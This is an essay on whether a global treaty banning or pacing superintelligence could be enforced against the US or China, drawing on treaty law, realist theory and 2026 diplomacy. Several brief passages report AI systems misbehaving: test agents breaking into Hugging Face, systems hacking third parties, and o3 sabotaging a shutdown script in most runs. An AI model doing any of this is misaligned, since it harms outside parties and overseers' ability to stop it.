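# Could a global treaty on superintelligence be enforced against states that want to defect?

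## What the treaty proposals are and how treaties bind states

A treaty on superintelligence would be an agreement between states to ban or slow the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI), or to keep it peaceful. ASI is AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. No such treaty exists, but campaigners, research groups, company heads and some governments have proposed versions of one or steps towards it. Their calls grew louder in the second half of 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

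The usual worry about these proposals is defection, which here means acting against an agreement, whether by secret cheating or by open breach. All treaties face this worry, but it is unusually serious for a treaty on ASI because the state most tempted to defect may be one that no other state can punish. The states with the most to gain from ASI are probably the ones already closest to building it, the United States and China. Both may already be too strong to punish, since they are nuclear powers with very large economies. Most treaty-breakers have to live with how other states react, but a state that broke this treaty and succeeded in building ASI might gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough that rivals could no longer resist or punish it.

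### How a treaty binds

The rules for making, breaking and leaving treaties come mostly from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The US never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law.

A state commits itself to most major treaties by ratifying them. If a minister signed a treaty capping the size of AI training runs, the signature would normally only oblige the state not to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decided whether to ratify. In the US, the president can ratify only after two-thirds of the senators present have voted in favour. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides.

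Even then, the treaty has to enter into force, under conditions its drafters choose. If they require any thirty ratifications, the treaty could bind thirty states with no advanced AI companies but not the US or China, since a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. If they require ratification by the US and China by name, either one can keep the treaty from entering into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has not entered into force because its text names 44 states that must all ratify it, and several of them never have.

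If the cap enters into force and a state then commits a "material" breach, roughly a violation of something essential to the treaty's purpose, the Vienna Convention lets the other parties suspend or end the treaty. In a treaty with many parties, they normally have to agree unanimously. An exception suited to arms control lets any of them suspend its own obligations without the others' agreement if the breach radically changes the position of them all. Injured states can also take countermeasures, such as withholding promised trade, as long as these are proportionate and involve no force.

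This works reasonably well for a trade deal, because if one side raises its tariffs the other can raise its own. It works badly for a ban on ASI, because the law mainly allows the injured parties to start building ASI too, and they signed the treaty to avoid that race.

Many arms treaties let a party leave lawfully after giving notice. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, requires three months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" behind the decision. If an ASI treaty had similar terms, a state could withdraw, wait out the notice period and then start a giant training run without violating the treaty.

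No world police force enforces treaties against states. The International Court of Justice in The Hague can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and it cannot enforce its own judgments. In 1986 it ruled that the US had acted unlawfully by supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The US rejected the ruling. Nicaragua then took the judgment to the Security Council, as the UN Charter allows, but the US vetoed the resolution calling for compliance.

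### The Security Council and the veto

The Security Council is the closest thing the world has to an enforcer. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the UN General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council can declare that something threatens international peace and then order sanctions or authorise military force. Its orders bind every UN member.

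Such a decision needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from any of the five permanent members. An abstention does not block it. The Charter requires a state to abstain from some votes about its own disputes, but only when the Council is recommending a peaceful settlement, not when it is voting on sanctions or force. A permanent member can therefore veto such measures against itself or an ally. Removing the veto would require a Charter amendment, which all five must ratify.

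So the Council could, at least on paper, punish a mid-sized country that hid a data centre from inspectors, but not the US or China. Other states could still impose sanctions or refuse to sell chips without the Council, but they would have to organise that themselves and bear the cost.

Aguirre (2026) recounts in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* that the heads of three AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, briefed the Council in September. They called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. None of these would require the Council to punish anyone.

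### Compliance, verification and enforcement

People often confuse compliance, verification and enforcement. Compliance means doing what the treaty requires. Verification is how parties check whether others are complying. Enforcement, in the broad sense used here, is anything that leaves a state worse off if it breaks the treaty than if it complies, from losing the other side's cooperation to facing sanctions or force.

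Compliance, verification and enforcement can each be present without the others. A state with no interest in ASI would comply with a ban that nobody checked. Inspectors could catch a violator and no government might be willing to act. A credible threat of sanctions does little if cheating stays hidden until it has succeeded. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) urges governments to invest in hardware verification technology so that a deal between the US and China becomes possible. That proposal addresses verification. Responding to a detected violation is a separate problem, and probably a harder one when the violator is a great power.

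### Three kinds of proposal

The proposals differ a lot in what they would make a state give up.

The main proposed peace treaty is the Universal Global Peace Treaty (UGPT). States that joined would renounce war, including war waged with or by a superintelligence, but could continue developing AI.

A ban would require a state to give up ASI itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, has drafted a treaty of this kind, and Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, argues that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, describes a national version, a US bill that would ban ASI permanently and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry. Courts and police could enforce such a law, but it would not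 bind China, and a later Congress could repeal it.

Under a pacing agreement, states would slow the development of the most advanced ("frontier") AI without necessarily stopping it, mainly to give research on controlling the systems time to catch up. The AI companies have taken up this idea, though so far they have described it mostly as domestic law. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei suggested the US Congress consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators placed inside the labs. He also suggested a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how smart a superintelligence may become relative to humans, with labs proving their safeguards before they cross each threshold. That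 proposal is somewhere between pacing and a ban, because it would temporarily prohibit everything above the current threshold.

Pacing looks like the easiest of these proposals for a state to accept, because it slows the development of ASI but still lets the state pursue it. It may also be the hardest to write into a treaty. A ban needs a definition of ASI, which is already difficult, while a pacing agreement needs an agreed measure of progress, a schedule, and someone both sides trust to judge when one of them has gone too fast.

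Amodei wanted legislation because he thought "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." That is plausible within one country, but between countries the law would be a treaty, with all the gaps described above.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Over the summer, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter urging the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development," but the letter did not define a mechanism for doing so. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. Anthropic said it wanted a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible. Both companies had paused training on new models after their systems hacked third parties,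 but they had largely restarted, and neither adopted a formal pause.

The US government's first response was discouraging. On 8 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was to lead the American side in talks with China, said at a public event, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Bessent was predicting what China would do and did not say whether a pause would be a good idea. The Center for American Progress notes that his remark could mean either that Chinese cooperation might change the American position or that the position might stay the same regardless.

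China had also set conditions. In a post that many observers took as a signal ahead of the talks, the state broadcaster CCTV asked for a "genuine security threat" to be distinguished from mere technological competition, and demanded that the US first prove that any rules bind American companies. Each government was asking for evidence that the other would be held to the deal.

Four days after Bessent's remark, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown, and Altman agreed within hours. Amodei warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

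Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng on 20 September. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two sides agreed to keep talking and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Within a week, during Xi Jinping's state visit to the US, the two governments announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents.

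The White House called this dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026). President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the White House's name does not mean that the two countries are negotiating about ASI. The channel lets a government report an incident if it chooses to, but gives the other government no way to check for unreported incidents.

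At the UN General Assembly, Trump had meanwhile rejected any international scheme to govern AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts the private talks with that public refusal. Finland and Norway, by contrast, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission support the call, and that it asks for mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body. The call is a political declaration, so it is not legally binding. Nor is the accord that the AI labs signed at the White House on 29 September, in which they promised to police themselves.

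Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, but without going into a specific definition. Neither government published any terms. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain always under human control. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation.

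Bessent afterwards said the presidents had agreed on one concrete point, that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. He added that this had "nothing to do with competition" and that American labs needed to keep their lead. He may well be right that competition is not at issue, which would help explain why the agreement was possible, because neither country has to slow down to keep it. The commitment is also weak. Bessent described it in a CNBC interview, and the Reuters story mentions no way to check whether either side keeps it.

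The newest initiative came from Britain on 30 November, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for urgent international agreement that humans must always retain control over AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails, including checks by independent experts and quick reporting of incidents. Burnham wants to turn them into a "Manchester Compact" when the UK chairs the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the call. It is unclear whether the compact would be a binding treaty, and the announcement specifies no consequences for a state that ignores the compact.

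VandeHei and Allen wrote on 2 December that the US had seen no new laws and "no real enforcement" in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay. The international record is no better. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Four positions

People give roughly four answers to the question of whether a treaty on superintelligence would hold. Realists, who explain what states do by power and self-interest in a world without a central authority, expect states to sign such a treaty and break it once the disadvantages of complying outweigh the benefits. Others think that states conform to social pressure, and would join and keep the treaty largely because their peers expected it of them. A third group thinks that self-interest would keep states in compliance, because each would be worse off in the race that followed a breach. The last group thinks that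 neither social pressure nor self-interest is enough alone, and that other states can coerce a violator through sanctions, control of the chip supply or, as a last resort, force.

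## The realist case that states would sign and then break the treaty

The political scientist Beth Simmons points out that some leading realists would admit that compliance with international law is fairly widespread. But realists don't think the treaties are the reason. Hans Morgenthau, an influential twentieth-century realist, wrote that in his experience states "will keep their bargains as long as it is in their interest." Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, cite this as a modern version of Machiavelli's advice that a prudent ruler should not keep his word when doing so would damage him. On this view, the US and China might sign a ban on superintelligence sincerely, and one of them might still break it later.

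### From anarchy to breach

The American political scientist John Mearsheimer has set out the reasoning step by step. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, starts from five assumptions:

1. No central authority stands above states. Realists call this "anarchy", by which they mean the absence of a higher ruler and not chaos.
2. Every state has some military capability with which it could hurt the others.
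3. No state can be certain what the others intend, and good intentions can change quickly.
4. States want above all to survive as sovereign states.
5. States think strategically about how to survive, though they sometimes miscalculate.

None of these assumptions describes states as aggressive. Mearsheimer argues that together they produce competition anyway. A state that only wants to survive still has to fear its neighbours, because they could attack it and it has nobody to call for help. So it relies on itself, and it tries to become stronger than its rivals because the strongest state is the safest. (Some realists reject the last step and think that states mostly try to preserve the existing balance of power.)

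A ban on ASI would leave all five assumptions in place. Neither American nor Chinese leaders could be certain that the other country had no lab working in secret, and a government that wrongly trusted the other might lose its independence. Each would therefore have a reason to run a secret programme as insurance, even if neither wanted to dominate the other, and would keep to the ban only as long as that seemed safer than breaking it.

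Liberal institutionalists, who think that rules can help selfish states cooperate, reply that states deal with each other repeatedly, so a state that cheats loses the benefits of later cooperation. This deterrent works best in trade, where a betrayed state can retaliate the following year. In military matters, Mearsheimer notes, a single betrayal might destroy a state, leaving it no chance to retaliate. If ASI gave its owner a decisive advantage, it would be one of the clearest examples of this problem.

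Two American law professors, Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, reach a similar conclusion about treaties with fewer assumptions. In *The Limits of International Law* (2005), they argue that international law is a product of states pursuing their interests, and that it does not push states to comply when compliance is against those interests. They still think international law matters, because it helps states coordinate and cooperate where both sides gain, so they are not realists in the political scientists' sense. But they doubt that treaties can solve problems that need many states to act together. If they are right, a deal between the US and China has better prospects than a universal treaty. *The Promise of International Law*, a 2006 review of their book, disputes this and finds no theoretical reason to think international law ineffective, whether two states are involved or many.

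### Relative gains

Mearsheimer thinks cooperation would be difficult even if nobody cheated, because states also care about relative gains, meaning how well they do compared with their rivals.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the US has 100 units of power and China has 80. A pacing agreement would spare both countries some accidents and wasteful spending, but Chinese labs are behind and would use the time to catch up, so the agreement is worth 10 units to the US and 25 to China. A second version, which gives the US a larger allowance of computing power, is worth 15 units to each.

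| | US | China | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| First version | 110 | 105 | 5 |
| Second version | 115 | 95 | 20 |

If the US cared only about absolute gains, meaning what it gets in itself, it would accept the first version, since 110 is more than 100. If it cares about relative gains, it also has to count the shrinking of its lead from 20 units to 5. A simple formula for this is:

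value of a deal = own gain − *k* × (rival's gain − own gain)

Here *k* is how much the state worries about the gap. The first version is worth 10 − 15*k* to the US, so the US should refuse it if *k* is above two-thirds. The second version leaves the gap unchanged, so it is worth 15 whatever *k* is.

So concern about relative gains rules out lopsided treaties more than treaties in general. Mearsheimer accepts that rivals can make deals that roughly reflect the distribution of power and satisfy their concerns about cheating, and he cites the arms control agreements of the Cold War as examples.

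By the same arithmetic, a breach can be attractive even when it hurts the state that commits it. Suppose that both countries sign the second version, and that if China broke it, China would lose 5 units in trade and the US would lose 20 units of power. For China the breach is worth −5 + 15*k*, which is positive if *k* is above one-third. Sanctions that would deter a state concerned only with its own wealth might therefore not deter one that also cares how it compares with its rival.

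A lot then depends on how large *k* is. Mearsheimer discusses arguments by two political scientists, Robert Powell and Duncan Snidal, about when it is small. Powell argues that states worry less about relative gains when the technology of war means attackers would suffer heavy losses, since a rival then can't do much with its extra strength. Snidal argues that they worry less when there are many states of similar strength, because a threatened state can find allies. Neither condition seems to hold for ASI. Only two countries lead the race, and ASI could greatly reduce an attacker's losses, though nobody knows whether it would overcome a nuclear deterrent.

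Mearsheimer thinks both conditions are uncommon. He counts nuclear weapons as defensive when each side can destroy the other, yet the superpowers still cared greatly about relative gains during the Cold War. Three decades after making this argument, Mearsheimer (2026) still treats competition between great powers as endemic to the modern system of states in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*. According to the magazine *India's World*, he expects China, Russia and the US to remain the only great powers for the next fifty years.

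### Ambiguity, incapacity and easy treaties

An obvious reply is that states mostly keep their treaties. The lawyer Louis Henkin wrote that almost all nations observe almost all of their obligations almost all of the time, and other lawyers have repeated it since. Chayes and Chayes, who are on Henkin's side, admit that they know of no evidence for his claim, but deny that realists have evidence for the opposite view. It isn't clear how to measure compliance. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to weigh the two invasions against the three borders. Chayes and Chayes conclude that both views are background assumptions, and that the useful question is which one helps people design better treaties.

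Chayes and Chayes prefer to assume that states tend to comply, for three reasons. Governments have limited time, so officials follow an existing rule by default instead of weighing its advantages and disadvantages every week, and anyone who proposes an outright violation has to persuade the rest. States also negotiate for years before they sign, so the final text usually reflects their interests, and the negotiations can change how they see those interests. Finally, governments feel some obligation to obey the law. Chayes and Chayes illustrate this with the treaty that limited American and Soviet defences against ballistic missiles. If the Soviet Union had built such defences without a treaty, the US would have made a limited military or political response, but building them in breach of a treaty would have provoked broad hostility and damaged relations for a long time.

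If states tend to comply, most violations need some explanation other than a decision to cheat. Chayes and Chayes blame ambiguous wording, governments that lack the capacity to do what they promised, and social or economic changes outside a government's control. Their remedies are clearer rules, better ways of settling disputes, technical help and more openness about what each party is doing. They see little use for punishment, which is expensive and hard to organise.

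A treaty on ASI would produce violations of this kind. A company might exceed a limit on training because the treaty's wording was unclear about whether preliminary experiments counted. A smaller country might lack officials who could inspect a data centre. Patient management would be a sensible response to either, but a much worse response to a government that had deliberately hidden a giant training run, which is the violation realists worry about.

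A high rate of compliance can also be misleading. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, explain why with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cuts to the music budget have done any harm. She attends concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and in a district that has cut nothing, and counts the mistakes. Both orchestras make very few, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestra that rehearses less may have switched to easier music.

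States also choose which treaties to negotiate, and they rarely spend years on one that they expect someone to keep violating. A good compliance record may therefore only show that states sign treaties that require little of them. Downs and colleagues measure how much a treaty requires by its "depth", which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

They then show, with a model of a trade agreement, that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. If one cheats, the other retaliates by raising its own tariffs. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A cut of 5 percent holds if the retaliation lasts for two periods, but even permanent retaliation can support a cut of at most about 37 percent. These figures depend on the model's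 assumptions and don't apply to AI, but the general point does. There may be a limit to how demanding a treaty can be when the worst penalty is that the other side stops complying too. A modest pacing agreement might fall below that limit and a permanent ban on ASI above it.

The record of arms control partly supports the realists. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), between the US and the Soviet Union, froze land-based missile launchers at about their existing number. The second left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Both sides could keep such agreements while doing more or less what they had already planned. Later treaties are harder for realists to explain. One eliminated a class of missiles in Europe, and another cut strategic warheads by about 40 percent. Downs and colleagues concede that some deep agreements, which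 require states to depart substantially from what they would otherwise have done, survive with little enforcement. But they doubt that these examples are as deep as they look, because the Soviet system that had built the weapons was collapsing. That might be right, but it makes their theory harder to test, because any apparently deep treaty that worked can be reinterpreted as shallow.

Their best counterexample to Chayes and Chayes comes from shipping. From 1954 to 1978 an international agreement limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water and let port authorities detain any ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. It helped that an inspector can see a tank much more easily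 than a discharge at night, but inspections were effective because ports could detain ships. An ASI treaty could likewise regulate visible equipment, such as chips and data centres, instead of what researchers do with it. The threat of detention would be harder to copy, because ports used it against private shipowners, and nobody could punish China or the US in the same way.

Downs and colleagues concede that new ideas, new technology and changing prices have done more for international cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. But they object that governments know much less about how to produce such changes on purpose.

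### The argument applied to AI

Colin Gray, a British-American strategist, argued in his 1992 book *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* that states need arms control when they might go to war with each other, but that the same risk of war keeps them from accepting limits that matter. In his view, only states friendly enough to do without such limits could accept them.

Gray goes further than Mearsheimer, who counts the Cold War agreements as real cooperation between enemies. His argument also seems too strong as a general rule. Enemies can disagree about nearly everything and still both want to avoid a particular disaster, such as an accidental nuclear war. The argument is more convincing for weapons that each side wants for use against the other than for something that both sides might fear in itself.

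In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg cite Gray and apply the realist case to AI. Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies.

They argue first that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, and that AI does not allow this. The same model can write a legal brief or help with a phishing attack, and an inspector's inventory would not show which it was doing. Second, they expect American courts and agencies to enforce the treaty on American companies, while the Communist Party would shield Chinese companies from it. Third, China is behind in the most advanced models and the hardware to run them, so a treaty that slowed everyone who complied would help it catch up. They conclude that the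 US should reject a treaty, deny chips, chipmaking tools and other inputs to China and its allies, and develop AI as quickly as possible.

The authors say that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the section containing the first of these arguments, and that the section's ideas came from a conversation between Claude and one of the authors.

The argument about counting is strong against a treaty that regulates how people use AI. It is weaker against a limit on training, because the largest training runs need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, and both are easier to count than phishing emails. Dodge and Hochberg's own alternative works only if the US can keep track of where advanced chips go, which they admit it currently does badly. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organisations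 seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Smuggling like this would weaken an ASI treaty, but it weakens export controls too. Export controls do require less cooperation, because the US doesn't need China's consent, or inspectors in China, to refuse to sell it chips.

Whether the country that is behind gains depends on the treaty's terms. If the treaty capped AI at a level that American labs had already reached and Chinese labs had not, China could catch up without cheating. If it froze both countries where they stood, the US would keep its lead for as long as both complied. And if China gained as much from American restraint as Dodge and Hochberg think, it would have a lot to lose by getting caught cheating, because the US would then start racing again.

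Their alternative, denying chips to China, would do nothing to make an American superintelligence safe, and by the estimates they cite it would work for only perhaps five to ten years. Yet they also cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 model, when nobody had told it to allow a shutdown, sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and they call it "incredibly important" to control the spread of the most advanced AI. Their policy makes much more sense if the main danger is China getting ASI first than if it is ASI itself.

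### Four claims that people run together

The claim that states would sign a treaty on ASI and then break it could mean several things, which have different consequences for the treaty.

A selfish state breaks a treaty if it expects to gain more from the breach than it expects to lose. Self-interest therefore doesn't imply that every state breaks its word as soon as it can, which is the strongest form of the realist claim. If that form were true, the treaty would be worse than useless, because it would hold back only the states naive enough to keep it. But realism is a view about what states want, and it doesn't settle how large the gain from cheating is, how likely other states are to notice, or what they would do about it. If cheating would probably be discovered and lead to heavy losses, the same selfish state complies. Realists could reply that whatever a state did must have been in its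 interest, but then no behaviour could count against their claim, which is roughly the complaint that Chayes and Chayes make.

The claim also makes it hard to see why anyone would sign. If every government expected the others to cheat, signing would gain them little beyond good publicity. If the US and China cared only about the gap between them, every gain for one would be a loss for the other, and they would never agree on a text. Signing and then breaking the treaty makes most sense for a state that expects the others to comply, or for one whose circumstances change after it signs.

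A more plausible worry is that states sign only shallow treaties. A treaty on ASI might then have an excellent compliance record and make almost no difference, because the US and China would have removed anything that slowed them down before signing. Nothing they agreed to in the autumn of 2026 slows either country down, which fits this pattern. But a few months of diplomacy is weak evidence, and Chayes and Chayes point out that a loose agreement can lead to more serious attention to a problem. Still, campaigners worried about shallow treaties should care less about how many states sign and more about what the treaty would require the US and China to stop doing.

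Goldsmith and Posner argue that states comply while their interests align. This position seems to merit more confidence than the other three because it can explain why rivals keep some arms agreements for years and later abandon them. It does not make a treaty on ASI pointless, but it suggests that the treaty could hold for a long time and then fail quickly, probably when one government came to believe that ASI was within reach and that it could control the result. The drafters would have to keep compliance worthwhile as the technology changed, which would be difficult in a text that both countries must ratify.

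Dodge and Hochberg's claim that autocracies cheat more than democracies is not really a realist one. Mearsheimer's five assumptions apply to every state, so a frightened democracy should cheat as readily as a frightened dictatorship. The claim is probably partly true, though. Chayes and Chayes, who are not realists, also think that the rule of law makes Western governments more inclined to keep treaties, and a secret programme is harder to run in a country with a free press. But democracies also break rules when it suits them. Downs and colleagues note that the US, Japan and Italy built warships above the limits of the 1920s naval treaty, and that the US, Canada and the European Community broke trade rules to please domestic industries. China's state broadcaster has demanded proof that any rules would bind American companies, which suggests that Beijing does not take American compliance for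 granted.

If autocracies do cheat more, the natural response is to insist on stricter inspections in China, not necessarily to give up on a treaty. Dodge and Hochberg reject that option because they think effective verification of AI is impossible. Their case against a treaty therefore depends at least as much on this technical judgement as on their view of the Chinese government.

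## The Universal Global Peace Treaty and the claim that states conform

Dodge and Hochberg reject a treaty on AI largely because they think nobody could verify it. Supporters of the proposed Universal Global Peace Treaty (UGPT) put much less weight on verification. They hope states would join and keep the treaty partly out of self-interest and partly because other states expected them to.

*Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* (Carayannis and Draper, 2022) is the main statement of the proposal. Elias Carayannis is at George Washington University, and John Draper works with the Center for Global Nonkilling, a peace organisation in Honolulu. They worry that a government might use ASI to fight for control of the world, or that an ASI might start such a war on its own behalf. They also worry that a nuclear power might attack a rival to stop it from building ASI first.

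### What the treaty would require

States that ratified the UGPT would promise not to declare or wage war on other states. The promise would cover nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber war in particular, including war fought with the help of ASI. A state that thought another party had broken the promise would complain to the UN. The parties would also commit to gradually reducing deaths from armed conflict and to including the treaty in peace education. The UGPT would enter into force once 40 UN members had ratified it, the same number that the convention against anti-personnel mines required.

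An optional protocol deals with civil wars. States that accepted it would agree to end their internal conflicts by negotiation, with a peace commission as arbitrator. There is also a separate Cyberweapons and Artificial Intelligence Convention, whose parties would undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep cyberweapons or "AGI or artificial superintelligence weapons". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI at or above the human level.)

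An earlier version of the treaty, described in Draper (2020), *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, required less of states. Its main text was "largely symbolic and not enforceable", and each state had to accept at least one of five optional protocols. One protocol renounced nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber war, and another renounced conventional war between states. The other three dealt with declarations of war, existing international conflicts and civil wars. A government could have joined by promising to negotiate an end to its civil war, without promising anything about its neighbours. Draper also hoped to use a breakthrough in fusion energy to launch the treaty, much as the US had tried in 1946 to use the arrival of nuclear fission to win a ban on atomic weapons. The 2022 article drops the fusion plan and moves the ban on war into the main text, which makes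 the treaty stronger but harder to sign.

Forty ratifications is a low threshold. Draper counts between 26 and 36 states without armed forces, so they could make up most of the first forty parties. That would be a problem if the aim is to stop an arms race. *Global, selective, or both?*, an article from March 2026, argues that only global agreements help against arms races in AI, because one country that starts building AI weapons gives the others a reason to follow. Carayannis and Draper accept that treaties are almost never universal, but they expect the UGPT to gain members as holdouts come to look bad.

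No state seems to have taken up the UGPT since 2022, when its authors wrote that much work remained before they could present it to the UN Secretary-General. Other peace campaigns are working on overlapping ideas. Wexler (2025), in *PEP Takes Global Peace Message to UN Disarmament Talks*, describes a petition for a treaty to end war between nations, which campaigners took to a UN meeting on nuclear weapons in March 2025. The most developed text is IFIT's *Draft Articles of The Convention for the Support, Protection and Acceleration* (2026), which covers the same ground as the UGPT's optional protocol. It would use incentives to encourage negotiation in civil wars, and reaching a draft took more than five years of research and interviews.

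### What the authors concede

Carayannis and Draper admit it is hard to know what states intend when they sign a peace treaty. If pure realism is right, they write, "all states would sign the treaty and then break it", and there would be no point in lobbying for it.

If that were true, the UGPT would easily get its forty ratifications, but peaceful and aggressive governments would sign alike, so other states couldn't use a signature to tell which kind they were facing. This would defeat one of the treaty's main purposes, since Carayannis and Draper want states to use it to signal peaceful intentions so that frightened rivals don't strike first. The treaty might even do some harm if a few governments believed in it and neglected their defences.

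But realism does not require so strong a concession. Goldsmith and Posner, for example, expect states to comply for as long as their interests align, and most states, most of the time, do not want to fight a war. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and would presumably keep the UGPT whether or not realism is true. So a realist should predict that nearly all states would keep the treaty nearly all the time, and that the few that wanted a war would break it. The UGPT would then have an excellent compliance record without having prevented any wars, which is the problem Downs and colleagues raise about shallow treaties.

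If realism is only partly true, it might describe some governments and not others. The UGPT would then restrain the governments that care what others think of them, and lobbying those governments would be worthwhile, but the treaty would fail against the ones its authors worry about most. Or realism might describe how all governments treat certain obligations. They might give way to social pressure when a rule requires little sacrifice but resist it when a rule threatens their military position. Lobbying for undemanding rules would then make sense, but lobbying for a ban on ASI might not. The historical evidence that Carayannis and Draper rely on fits this second possibility quite well.

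### What Mantilla found in the archives

They answer the realist with a study by Giovanni Mantilla, a political scientist at Cambridge. In *Conforming Instrumentalists*, Mantilla (2017) asked why the US and Britain joined the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect wounded soldiers, shipwrecked sailors, prisoners of war and civilians. Governments usually make such decisions in secret and may give misleading reasons in public, so he read American and British archival records from the years when officials were deciding whether to sign and ratify. The officials were also deciding whether to attach reservations, which are statements that exclude or modify particular obligations.

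The rival theories predict different things about these records. Realists would expect officials to have wanted the good publicity of joining while planning to decide case by case whether to comply. Rational institutionalists think states build rules out of self-interest, to make each other's behavior predictable, so they would expect officials to ask mainly whether enemies would show the same restraint. Constructivists think a state's identity and its relations with other states shape what it wants, so they would expect officials to talk about their country's standing.

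According to Carayannis and Draper, Mantilla found that officials did talk about immediate self-interest, but that references to social influences were more "pervasive". Realist reasoning dominated only where the government found a particular provision especially hard to accept.

The American officials cared about "the court of public opinion", and partly for this reason they thought the US would not necessarily stop complying if an enemy broke the rules. British officials argued that Britain, as "a civilized state", should take the lead on a major treaty. Some in London doubted that the rules were workable or that enemies would reciprocate, but concern about "world opinion" outweighed these doubts. The Americans also wanted to ratify before the Soviet Union to deny it a propaganda victory, but the Soviet Union ratified first.

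Mantilla calls this mixture of motives "conforming instrumentalism". He concludes that the two governments were less self-serving than some realists assume and more sensitive to social pressure than most rational institutionalists and liberals allow.

He describes several ways social pressure might work. A government might come to believe that following humane rules is right, or it might want to keep its standing within a group of similar countries. Rival groups of countries might also compete to look morally superior to each other, which seems the most relevant to the US and China. Mantilla thought that the Cold War had probably helped the Geneva Conventions in this way, by sharpening the contest between the "civilized" world and its opponents. Wylie and Crossland (2016), in *The Korean War and the Post-war Prisoner of War Regime, 1945–1956*, emphasise the damage instead, writing that Cold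 War tensions "contaminated international dialogue" about humanitarian rules. Both could be right, since rivalry can make governments keener to look humane and less able to agree on a text.

Mantilla's later work on civil wars gives clearer evidence of pressure, because governments changed their positions. Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions sets minimum rules for internal conflicts. In Opinio Juris' *Lawmaking Under Pressure Symposium* (2021), he describes how Britain, France and the US at first publicly opposed new law in this area but ended up endorsing it, or at least not obstructing it. He argues that social pressure during the negotiations made them accept rules they had not wanted.

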